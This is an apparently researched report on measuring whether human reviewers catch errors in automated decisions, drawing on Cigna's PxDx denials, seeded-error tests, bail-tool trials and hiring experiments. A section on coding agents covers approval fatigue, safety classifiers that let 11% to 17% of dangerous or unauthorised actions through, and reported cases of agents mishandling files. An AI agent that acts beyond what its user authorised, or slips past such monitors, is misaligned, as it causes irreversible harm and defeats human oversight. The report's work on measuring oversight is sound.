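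According to internal documents, doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said that the doctors approved denials in batches without opening patient files. One former Cigna doctor said that a batch of 50 took 10 seconds. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in two months. At 1.2 seconds each, these would have taken about 40 hours, which is how long the lender's two reviewers have for 1,000 applications.

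Cigna's process would have passed some of the checks, because a doctor with the authority to decide signed each denial before the patient received it. But the doctors did not look at the patients' records and had no time to do so. They also received a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases, which gave them little incentive to slow down.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that PxDx let doctors reject claims without examining them, but declined to give details. It said it created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings. It also pointed out that the reviews took place after treatment, so they affected who paid and did not deny anyone care. In court it later called the article "misleading and inflammatory", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*.

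Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who helped develop PxDx, agreed that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims. He defended the practice by saying that the list identified claims Cigna had a right to deny, and that reviewing each one by hand would require many more medical directors. If the list is accurate, a doctor's signature may add nothing but cost. But that is a reason to automate the decision openly, not to have doctors sign letters about files they haven't read.

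A central question in a lawsuit that Cigna customers filed in California in July 2023 was whether the company had promised them a doctor's judgment. Their insurance plans required a medical director to decide whether treatment was medically necessary, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Refuses to Dismiss Challenge to Plan Administrator's Use of Automated*. The insurance broker NFP reports that Cigna argued that it had discretion to interpret the plans as allowing PxDx, and that it told patients and doctors when it had used the system. In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd rejected Cigna's argument and let part of the case continue. In his view, a process in which a medical director merely pushes the button conflicts with the plain language of the plan, Courthouse News reports.

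At that stage a court assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the judge did not find that the doctors had really spent 1.2 seconds per claim. Cigna also won several points. The judge dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because the plaintiffs had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) also explains why three of the six plaintiffs could not continue with their claims about PxDx. A record of how Cigna handled each claim was enough to settle the question. Cigna presented evidence that it sends a separate letter with every PxDx denial and that these three plaintiffs had no such letters, and they offered no evidence against this.

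In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied breaking federal benefits law and denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". By August 2026 it had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The court has scheduled the trial for 30 November 2027. A second class action about PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

Maryland's insurance regulator told the reporters that medical directors who rubber-stamped the software's output would find it difficult to comply with state law. In May 2023, ProPublica reported, the House Committee on Energy and Commerce asked Cigna for internal documents. The committee's chair noted that members of Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans for older and disabled people, appealed about one in five refusals to authorise treatment in advance. About 80% of those appeals succeeded.

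Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial. If 80% of those appeals also succeeded, 1,000 denials would lead to 50 appeals and 40 reversals. Nobody would have rechecked the other 950. The share of mistakes among them might not be 80%, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, and the two kinds of denial differ. But the low number of reversals would not be evidence that the denials were right.

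### Errors that a capable reviewer can still miss

A control that fails any one of these checks is nominal for the cases concerned, although passing them all shows only that the reviewer could catch errors.

Nick van Terheyden, a physician and one of the patients in the Cigna reporting, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay because it considered the test medically unnecessary. When he appealed, a different Cigna doctor, who had the authority to reverse the denial, reviewed the case and referred to his records. The doctor upheld the denial because the records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, though van Terheyden probably could not have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer decided that it was justified, and Cigna paid.

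This is a single case, and ProPublica doesn't report how long the second doctor spent on the appeal. Still, an auditor would have found an individual review with a written reason, though the reason was poor.

Reviewers who are free to override a system can also introduce new errors. One adviser at a German bank said colleagues in the credit department had turned down a sound business customer because another company in the same sector had once defaulted. Sele and Chugunova likewise found that predictions became slightly less accurate when people could adjust them.

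## Measuring whether reviewers catch errors

Once an auditor knows that reviewers could catch errors, the next step is to measure how many they do catch. Most organisations already know their approval rate, because review software usually counts approvals automatically. But a high approval rate doesn't by itself show whether reviewers are rubber-stamping, as a critic may claim, or the system is accurate, as a vendor may claim.

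### Why an approval rate settles nothing

Suppose one of the lender's reviewers overrides all 50 wrong recommendations and none of the 950 correct ones. This reviewer's approval rate is 95%. A reviewer who overrides 5% of recommendations at random also has an approval rate of 95%, but catches only 2.5 of the 50 errors on average. The other 47.5 overrides reverse correct recommendations.

| | 50 wrong recommendations | 950 correct recommendations |
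|---|---|---|
| Reviewer overrides | Caught errors: 50 (perfect) or 2.5 (random) | False overrides: 0 (perfect) or 47.5 (random) |
| Reviewer approves | Missed errors: 0 (perfect) or 47.5 (random) | Correct approvals: 950 (perfect) or 902.5 (random) |

Two rates separate these reviewers, one from each column:

catch rate = caught errors / all wrong recommendations

false-override rate = false overrides / all correct recommendations

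The perfect reviewer has a catch rate of 100% and a false-override rate of 0%. For the random reviewer, both are 5%. If *C* is the catch rate and *F* the false-override rate, the lender's approval rate is

1 − (0.05 × *C* + 0.95 × *F*)

Many combinations of *C*, the share of errors caught, and *F*, the share of correct recommendations reversed, produce the same approval rate. If 5% of recommendations are wrong, a reviewer who approves 95% of them could be catching every error and reversing no correct recommendations, catching 40% of errors and reversing 3.2% of correct recommendations, or catching no errors and reversing 5.3% of correct recommendations.

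A catch rate can also mislead on its own. A reviewer who overrides half of all recommendations at random will catch about half of the errors. Reviewers show they can tell good recommendations from bad ones only if their catch rate is higher than their false-override rate. Whether they improve the lender's decisions overall also depends on how common errors are.

An approval rate does set an upper limit on the catch rate when the auditor knows roughly how often the system is wrong. If the lender's reviewers approve 99% of recommendations, they override only 10 a week, so they can't catch more than 10 of the 50 errors, or 20%. But if the system made only one error in 1,000, reviewers with the same approval rate could catch every error.

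If approval rates are high, requiring reviewers to override a quota of decisions would be a mistake. Reviewers could meet a 5% quota by overriding decisions at random, which takes less time than reviewing them carefully.

### How to seed errors

The lender can't calculate the catch rate from its log, because nobody has marked which recommendations were wrong. It could recheck a random sample of decisions, but with one error in every 20 recommendations, finding 60 errors would mean rereading about 1,200 files, which would take 240 hours at 12 minutes each. The lender can get the same kind of evidence with much less work by using seeded errors, which are known mistakes placed among real cases to see whether reviewers catch them. For organisations that use automated decisions, the ICO's *Human review* lists a similar method, "mystery shopping" exercises with deliberately misleading information,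 as one way to ensure that a reviewer's input is meaningful.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe did this with breast cancer screening at a large academic hospital (*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, 2013). Over nine months, they slipped 100 old mammograms, half of which showed cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists. The lender can adapt their method.

The lender first has to choose realistic errors. Rechecking 400 past files would take 80 hours and turn up about 20 real mistakes, enough to give some idea of what the system tends to get wrong. Staff can then build seeded files with similar errors, keeping about the same ratio of wrongful approvals to wrongful rejections. Each file must contain evidence that a careful reviewer could use to spot the error, such as a letter about a severance payment when the system has treated the applicant as having no income, because otherwise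 reviewers could catch the error only by luck.

The tester also has to be sure of the right answer to each case. Evans and her colleagues used cancers confirmed by biopsy, and normal mammograms from women who showed no sign of cancer for at least two more years. The lender could ask two experienced colleagues to decide each case without seeing the system's recommendation, and drop any case they disagree on.

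Next, the lender hides the seeded files among real ones. The seeded files should have the same format as the real ones, arrive at ordinary times and go to both reviewers throughout the day. The hospital researchers gave each mammogram a made-up name, date of birth and identification number, but kept the true year of birth because a patient's age has to fit the image. None of the radiologists reported noticing that a case did not belong.

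The lender must then stop each seeded case before it has any effect. The software should record the reviewer's decision but not send a letter, release money or count the case in the lender's statistics. Staff should check this block with a harmless case before the test begins. Evans and colleagues blocked their cases from official interpretation, and the radiologists learned that a case was a test only if they tried to file a final abnormal report.

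Seeded errors measure only the catch rate. The hospital team estimated the false-override rate from the 50 normal mammograms, 20% of which the radiologists wrongly flagged. The lender can more easily recheck every override, because reviewers usually override few cases. If they override 30 a week, an experienced colleague can recheck them all in six hours and count those in which the system was right. Dividing that count by the roughly 950 correct recommendations gives the false-override rate.

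Secret tests can damage trust between staff and managers, but the lender can tell reviewers that test cases will appear from time to time without saying which week. The radiologists, for example, had agreed in writing to take part in the study.

### How many seeded errors are enough?

Suppose the lender seeds 60 errors and its reviewers catch 12. The catch rate is 12 / 60 = 20%, but chance could have made that figure higher or lower than the reviewers' usual rate. A common way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson score interval. If *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of seeded errors and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval, its two ends are

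[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 0.2 and *n* = 60, this gives 11.8% to 31.8%. If the lender repeated the test many times, about 95% of the intervals it calculated this way would contain the true rate. The next table shows how the interval narrows as the lender uses more seeds, if reviewers still catch 20% of them.

| Seeded errors | Caught | 95% interval for the catch rate |
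|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 8% to 42% |
| 60 | 12 | 12% to 32% |
| 240 | 48 | 15% to 26% |
| 1,000 | 200 | 18% to 23% |

Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many seeds, so the lender should decide how precise an answer it needs. Its board wants no more than 20 wrong decisions a week, which requires a catch rate of at least 60%. The reviewers caught 12 of 60 seeds, and even the top of the interval is only about half the required rate, so this sample is enough to show that they fall short.

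Showing that reviewers *meet* the standard is harder. If they caught 40 of 60 errors, or 67%, the interval would run from 54% to 77%, so their true rate could still be below 60%. They would have to catch at least 44 of the 60 for the whole interval to be above the 60% standard.

The lender should also be careful about judging reviewers individually. If a reviewer catches 6 of 30 seeded errors, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate runs from about 10% to 37%. That is too wide for most comparisons between two colleagues, and certainly for deciding bonuses.

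The interval accounts only for chance, not for seeded errors that are easier to catch than real ones or for reviewers who know they are being tested. A larger sample can't fix either problem and may make a biased estimate look more trustworthy.

### Why rare errors are easy to miss

After the test in the clinic, six of the radiologists looked at all 100 mammograms again in a laboratory, where half of the cases showed cancer. The radiologists had missed 30% of the seeded cancers in the clinic, where about 1% of cases had cancer even with the extra mammograms. In the laboratory they missed 12% of the same cancers. All six found 7 of the 15 cancers that the radiologists had missed in the clinic.

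This pattern is called the low-prevalence effect. In the experiment that made it famous, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than how common cancer was. The radiologists in the laboratory knew they were in a study and that no patient was waiting for a result. The researchers argue that this should have made them less careful, so it probably doesn't explain why they found more cancers.

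People might miss rare targets because they become worse at seeing them or because they become less willing to report them. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found strong support for the second explanation. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before reporting one, a shift of 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other items did not change reliably. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest effects and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

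The experiments are relevant to the lender because in most of them targets appeared in 2% to 5% of cases, and 5% of the lender's recommendations are wrong. Expertise made no detectable difference to the effect. However, participants were searching visually for things like letters, weapons and tumours, which is a different task from reading a loan file. It is therefore only an inference that the lender's reviewers become reluctant to override recommendations because they so rarely need to.

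Feedback can make that reluctance worse. The shift was larger when people learned after every case whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all such feedback confirms that nothing was there, which teaches people to expect nothing next time. If the lender's software confirmed each correct approval, it might discourage reviewers from overriding. Caruso and colleagues found no such effect when people got a summary after a block of cases, but all of that evidence came from one publication.

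### When there are too many seeds

If reviewers miss errors partly because errors are rare, adding many seeds at once will change the behaviour the lender wants to measure. Putting all 60 into one week would give the reviewers 110 errors among 1,060 applications, about twice the usual error rate. Spreading them over 12 weeks would add only five a week and raise the rate from 5% to about 5.5%. Evans and colleagues added theirs slowly for the same reason.

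Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested what happens when seeds are common. They asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls. In one block, 10% of 250 displays contained a T. In another, about half of the students got 50 extra displays scattered among the real ones. All of the extra displays contained a T, which raised the overall share with a T to 25%. After each extra display, the students saw where the T was. These students found more of the Ts in the real displays in this block, and false alarms stayed rare.

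Further experiments suggested that the extra displays helped by making targets seem more common, not through the feedback alone. They mainly helped people spot the kind of target they saw most often in those displays. If the lender seeded only wrongful approvals, its reviewers might get better at spotting those but no better at spotting wrongful rejections.

Seeds can therefore help keep reviewers alert, but the lender would have to keep using them. A catch rate from a month with many seeds is a poor guide to months without any. Having two people check each case is another way to find more errors, and *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve detection over this approach. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, an earlier method that used bursts of frequent targets also increased false alarms.

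### Easy seeds and warned reviewers

Airports have the most experience with seeded errors. Their X-ray machines can project a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb onto the picture of a real bag and record whether the security officer notices it. Many countries require this system, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). Under EU rules, officers at many airports must take remedial training and pass a test before they return to screening if they catch too few of the images.

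At the European airport in the study, officers caught 88% of the projected images. But the researchers had 51 officers rate 600 of the images, and the ratings suggest that 34% looked fake, either because they contained a visible flaw or because they showed an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse where no attacker would put it. The share was 65% for images projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for those projected onto a bag.

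Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the system still serves its purpose because two thirds of the images looked realistic. That may be true for keeping officers alert, but if a third of the seeds look fake, they can inflate the measured catch rate. If 20 of the lender's 60 seeds look fake and the reviewers catch all of them, along with 20% of the other 40, they catch 28 of the 60, or 47%, which is more than twice the rate at which they catch realistic errors.

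High scores on projected images also don't guarantee high scores elsewhere. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95% for baggage screeners. That figure and the 88% catch rate come from different tests in different places, so we can't attribute the gap to fake-looking images alone. The gap is still a reason for the lender to ask how its seeded errors compare with real ones before it relies on the result.

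Seeded errors can also be too hard. A radiologist had originally read some of the hospital's cancer mammograms as normal, and the cancer in them was visible only in hindsight. A test of only such cases would make careful reviewers look careless. A catch rate describes performance on a particular set of errors, so the lender should publish a description of the set along with the rate. The set will not include errors that nobody at the lender has thought of.

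Reviewers who know when a test will happen may slow down until it ends. The lender can check its log for this. If reviewers spent 2.4 minutes on each file in March, 4 minutes during the test in April and 2.4 minutes again in May, the April catch rate probably doesn't apply to the other months. A sudden rise in overrides of *real* cases during the test would be another sign. Reviewers may also warn each other after finding a seed, which is another reason to give each reviewer different files.

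### Approving an AI agent's actions

The largest recent test with seeded errors involved software development. Coding agents are AI systems that write software and can also act on the user's computer, for example by running commands or changing files. Many ask for permission before doing anything that could cause harm, which puts a human in the loop for each such action.

When requests of this kind are frequent and nearly all harmless, people can stop reading them. This is called approval fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of coding agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user approval contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, in some cases to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files.

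Those reports describe only cases that went wrong, so they can't show how often people catch a dangerous request. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, tested this for its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes the study, for which the company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the evaluation was about.

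Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and approving it did not run anything harmful. Each tester got only one seeded error, too few to make dangerous commands seem common.

The testers stopped the command in 143 of 1,053 cases, a catch rate of 13.6%. With so many people, the 95% interval is only about 12% to 16%. Anthropic also gave the same commands to an automated classifier, a program that judges whether an action is safe, and it blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The company's other figures make it possible to fill in the whole comparison:

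| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers added very little to the classifier in this test. They caught 6 of the 116 commands it let through, or about 5%.

Anthropic also reports that testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Approval fatigue would produce this drop, but so could the low-prevalence effect, since a tester who has seen 50 harmless requests has good reason to expect another. Some of the drop may also come from differences between testers, because people who click through requests quickly reach their fiftieth sooner. Anthropic does not say whether the vendor chose the moment of the test at random or how many testers each figure covers.

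Each of the lender's reviewers spends 2.4 minutes per application, which comes to 50 decisions in two hours. Nobody has shown that the reviewers tire as the testers did, but the lender could find out by seeding errors early and late in the day and comparing the two catch rates.

The company was testing its own product and used the results to explain why it was replacing most requests with the classifier by default, so an independent repeat would be valuable. The test's design could also bias the result in either direction. Testers had none of their own files at stake, which may have made them careless, but they knew they were being evaluated and the commands were clearly dangerous, which should have made the errors easier to catch. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in a blog post also called *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constant requests wear people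 down but points out that the classifier would still have let 11% of the commands through.

The post gives no false-override rate for the testers or the classifier in this experiment, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, is somewhat reassuring. In a test on 10,000 real actions from the company's staff, the classifier of the time wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless ones. It also missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, though with so few cases the interval runs from about 9% to 30%.

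### What ordinary approvals can and can't show

In ordinary use, people approved 97% of Claude Code's permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users approve by reflex, although it says most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. By itself, the figure is as ambiguous as the lender's approval rate, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 3% deserved a refusal.

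The contrast with plans is more informative because it shows that users object to some things. A plan describes the agent's intended actions in words that the user can compare with the original request. But users may also reject a plan because it needs a small change or they have a better idea, so the 39% isn't a catch rate either. The seeded commands are much stronger evidence of poor review than either figure.

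The 97% also leaves out actions that users were never asked to approve. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point turned off permission requests or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests turned off. An auditor who calculates an approval rate from the remaining requests could miss most of the actions that nobody reviewed.

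*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey by researchers with no connection to Anthropic, points in the same direction. Wu, Wermke and colleagues asked 203 developers how they check the code that agents write and the actions that agents ask to take. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The figure was 67% among the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An organisation's thorough code reviews therefore do not show that anyone checks what its agents do while they work.

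Developers who knew about the risks did not seem to review more carefully. Of those aware of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported none. People who use agents more may simply hear about more problems, but the difference remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who compared the old and new versions of the code line by line were less likely to approve several kinds of risky action without close review. The data are self-reported and the sample was not representative, so the survey can't be used to estimate what share of errors reviewers catch.

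### Approving more and interrupting more

People who stop approving each action may still be paying attention. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reported that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between one user message and the next), compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions.

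Anthropic thinks that new users check each action beforehand and rarely need to step in later, but that as they gain experience they let the agent work, watch it and intervene when something goes wrong. That would be a sensible use of attention, since it avoids the stream of harmless requests that wore down the testers. However, experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, and Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some of the change may be people finding the settings they prefer. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users left more than 90% of turns uninterrupted.

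An interruption rate, like an approval rate, doesn't show whether the reviewers' decisions were right. Anthropic used Claude to classify the reasons for a sample of 500,000 interruptions. Users interrupted to provide missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and because they had received enough help to continue alone in 7%. Only some of these interruptions would count as catching an error.

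Timing also matters, because a user watching an agent may notice a mistake only after it has happened, which is too late if the action can't be undone. Irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer, seem to be rare. Anthropic estimates that they make up 0.8% of agent actions by customers who build on its models. For other actions, noticing a mistake quickly may be enough.

A company could test whether experienced users catch more mistakes by planting harmless ones, with the users' prior consent, in sessions that run without approvals. It would record how many mistakes users stop, how long they take, and how often they interrupt work that was going well.

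## Comparing decisions with and without the reviewer

Reviewers who catch errors can still leave an organisation worse off, because some of their overrides reverse correct recommendations. Suppose the lender's reviewers override 30 recommendations a week, 10 of them wrong and 20 correct. They remove 10 of the system's 50 errors and add 20 of their own, so the lender now makes 60 wrong decisions.

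To see what review contributes, the lender needs to know how the system does alone, how the reviewers do without it, and how the two do together. Suppose the reviewers would make 100 errors without the system:

| Who decides | Wrong decisions per 1,000 applications |
|---|---|
| System alone | 50 |
| Reviewers alone | 100 |
| Reviewers with the system's recommendations | 60 |

A vendor could truthfully say that the system cuts the reviewers' errors by 40%, even though the reviewers raise the system's errors by 20%. The vendor's figure is a good reason to give reviewers the system, but it doesn't show that the system needs them.

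### Assigning cases at random

The most reliable method is to choose at random which applications get a review. Each week the lender could send 500 to the reviewers and let the system decide the other 500. If the reviewed group has consistently better or worse results, review is the likely cause. The reviewers should spend only 20 hours on their 500, because with the usual 40 they would have 4.8 minutes for each application instead of 2.4, and the test would make their usual reviews look better than they are.

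Organisations that can't let a system decide alone, for legal or safety reasons, can still record its recommendation in every case and vary at random whether the human sees it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports interim results from such a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. In 1,891 cases, judges decided whether to release an arrested person without payment or to require cash bail. In about half of them, picked at random, the judges also saw the recommendation of a tool that scores the risk of missing court or committing a new crime.

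Judges' decisions differed from the tool's recommendation in 30% of cases when the judges had not seen it and in 24% when they had. Seeing it did not significantly change how often they were wrong. But the tool alone would probably have done worse than the judges, mainly because it would have required bail from more people who would have stayed out of trouble. Llama 3, a language model given the same facts, was also harsher and less accurate than the judges, though current models might do better.

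In this court, then, people's freedom to depart from the system was valuable, but the system's advice added little. It is common in courts for such advice to add little. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviews the research on criminal justice and concludes that such tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions.

One weakness of randomising case by case is that a reviewer who sees recommendations in half of the cases may come to rely on them, or learn when to distrust them, and carry the habit over to the other half. Wang and Baiocchi (2026) analyse this problem in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*. Only 51 of the 274 trials they reviewed dealt with such changes in behaviour. They propose randomising reviewers instead, so that some always get recommendations, some never do, and the rest start or stop at different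 times.

This design separates effects that a single average would combine. Suppose the lender's reviewers make 100 errors per 1,000 applications unaided, 45 when they first get recommendations, and 60 a year later. The recommendations initially reduce errors by 55, but habituation adds back 15, leaving an overall reduction of 40. If the reviewers then made 110 errors without the system, they would have lost some of their original skill. Two reviewers are too few for this design, but the lender can at least repeat its comparison after some months.

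### Replaying past cases

An organisation that can't randomise live decisions can replay old ones. The lender could take loan files from two years ago, remove everything that staff added after the decision, and run the current system on them. Its reviewers would then decide the same files at their normal pace, half with the recommendation and half without. No applicant is at risk, and the lender already knows the outcome of loans that have had time to succeed or fail.

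The result is less trustworthy than a live trial's. The reviewers know that nobody is waiting for an answer, so they may take more or less care than usual. If the system's developers trained it on the same loans, it will look better than it would on new applications. The files also show outcomes only for people who got a loan.

### When nobody can see the right answer

The lender never learns which of its rejected applicants would have repaid, a gap that statisticians call the selective labels problem. Random assignment gets around part of it, as Ben-Michael and colleagues show. The lender's errors are the approved applicants who default plus the creditworthy applicants it rejects. The second number equals all creditworthy applicants minus those who got a loan and repaid it. Nobody knows how many applicants are creditworthy, but in two random groups of the same size the number is the same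 on average, so it drops out of the comparison:

change in errors = change in defaults − change in repaid loans

Suppose the system alone approves 700 of 1,000 applicants, of whom 25 default and 675 repay. In an equally large group with reviewers, the lender approves 690, of whom 25 default and 665 repay. Review has added 10 errors, because defaults are unchanged but 10 fewer people received a loan and repaid it. The lender can work this out without knowing which rejections were wrong. However, a 95% interval of plus or minus 10 errors per 1,000 would require about 21,000 applications in each group, or 43 weeks' worth in total.

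Looking only at the overrides is faster, because every other decision is the same with or without review. Suppose the reviewers' 30 overrides consist of 10 approvals of people the system would have rejected and 20 rejections of people it would have approved. The lender eventually learns that 5 of the 10 extra borrowers repaid and 5 defaulted, so those approvals left the total number of errors unchanged. It never learns whether the other 20 people would have repaid. Review removed 20 errors if all of them would have defaulted, and added 20 if all would have repaid. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated limits of this kind for the bail tool, using both random groups to narrow them. The limits tend to be narrower when the human and the system agree more often.

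In other cases the facts are available but people disagree about the right decision. The outcome may not settle the disagreement, since a borrower who was a sound risk can still lose their job and default. The lender should therefore set the standard in advance, such as whether the evidence in the file showed that the applicant could afford the repayments. At least two experienced assessors can then apply it to each overridden case without knowing what the system or the reviewer decided.

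The lender should keep the cases on which the assessors disagree, unlike in a test with seeded errors, because review may matter most in those cases. It can count the disputed overrides first as right and then as wrong. If the assessors find 8 of the 30 overrides right and 16 wrong, and disagree about 6, then review added a net 2 to 14 errors. The lender would not have to settle the six disputes to know that review was increasing its errors.

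### When review pays for itself

Fewer errors isn't always the right goal, because some errors cost more than others. Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *C* the catch rate and *F* the false-override rate. Let *M* be the cost of a missed error, *W* the cost of a wrong override and *K* the cost of reviewing one case. For the average case, a review prevents losses of *C* × *e* × *M*. It causes losses of *F* × (1 − *e*) × *W* and costs *K* to carry out. It is worth having when

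*C* × *e* × *M* > *F* × (1 − *e*) × *W* + *K*

With 10 right and 20 wrong overrides, the lender's catch rate is 10 / 50 = 20% and its false-override rate is 20 / 950 = 2.1%. Multiplying the condition by the week's 1,000 applications gives

10 × *M* > 20 × *W* + 1,000 × *K*

Leaving out the cost of review, this holds only if a missed error costs more than twice as much as a wrong override. If the reviewers earn $30 an hour, their 40 hours cost $1,200 a week, and a missed error must cost at least $120 more than twice the cost of a wrong override.

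The reviewers in this example aren't guessing. They are nearly ten times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a correct one. But there are 19 correct recommendations for every wrong one, so even a low false-override rate produces many mistakes. If both kinds of mistake cost the same and review is free, the condition becomes

*C* / *F* > (1 − *e*) / *e*

| Share of recommendations that are wrong | How many times higher than the false-override rate the catch rate must be |
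|---|---|
| 20% | more than 4 |
| 10% | more than 9 |
| 5% | more than 19 |
| 1% | more than 99 |

Reviewers therefore have to become more selective as the system improves. Reviewers who improved the decisions of last year's system may worsen this year's, even if they work the same way, so the lender should repeat the comparison after each major update.

The lender should also apply the condition separately to recommended approvals and rejections, because the costs are reversed. Suppose a bad loan costs it $5,000 and turning away a good customer costs $500. Of the 20 approvals that reviewers turn into rejections, 5 prevent a bad loan and 15 lose a good customer, for a gain of $17,500. Of the 10 rejections they turn into approvals, 5 win a good customer and 5 create a bad loan, for a loss of $22,500. Overall, the overrides lose $5,000, but the lender would gain $17,500 if it let reviewers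 override only approvals.

Those figures count only the lender's money. Someone wrongly refused a loan may lose a home or a business, and a lender that ignores such losses will conclude that reviewing rejections is a waste. People can reasonably disagree about how to weigh these losses, so it helps to report how the answer changes with the weights. Ben-Michael and colleagues did this for bail. When they counted missed court dates, the data favoured judges over the tool if requiring bail unnecessarily was at least 1.63 times as bad as wrongly releasing someone without it. For new violent crime, the threshold was 0.35. The data didn't favour the tool alone at any ratio they tried, from 0.01 to 100.

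### The Joint Research Centre's experiment

Review is supposed to make decisions less discriminatory as well as more accurate, and the EU's AI Act requires human oversight partly to protect people from discrimination. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes an experiment in which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals provide that protection.

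The researchers recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. Each spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers, as a stand-in for a job. Each also decided how much to repay if a banker lent them 100 points that grew to 300. The team then trained AI models to predict who would perform well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score. They strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality.

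Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals from the two countries each made 12 choices between two applicants. The researchers randomly assigned them to work without AI (460 people), with a fair AI (474) or with a generic one (477). The AI graded each applicant overall and on each characteristic. The researchers told people with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had actually done.

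People followed both AIs equally often, although the researchers had expected them to follow the fair one more. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Choosing at random would have matched the AI 50% of the time, so the professionals were far from rubber-stamping its grades.

Still, this slight influence affected who got chosen. Without AI, the professionals favoured women over men and Germans over Italians. With the fair AI the preference for women disappeared, and with the generic AI it turned into a preference for men. The fair AI didn't remove the bias against Italians, and the generic AI made it worse. The professionals' stated preferences affected their choices about as much with either AI as without one.

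The full report, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, describes the gender result more cautiously. It says that the generic AI reduced the bias against men, and that a bias against women appeared among male professionals. The report also makes the three-way comparison for performance:

| Average result of the chosen applicants | Professionals alone | Professionals with generic AI | Generic AI alone | Professionals with fair AI | Fair AI alone |
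|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking: points repaid on a loan of 100 | 109.1 | 109.8 | 119.8 | 107.2 | 114.9 |
| Hiring: correct sums | 59.1 | 59.9 | 64.8 | 59.9 | 61.2 |

Without AI, the professionals did about as well as random selection, and AI did not improve their performance. Both AIs would have done better alone, though their advantage may be exaggerated because the researchers did not test the models on a separate group of applicants. The generic AI alone would have performed best, but it graded men above women. An organisation that cares about discrimination therefore has to measure it separately from performance, in both the AI's recommendations and the final decisions.

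Asking the professionals would not have revealed any of this. They rated the two AIs as equally fair, although the researchers had told them how each one treated gender and nationality. Those who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed it than the others.

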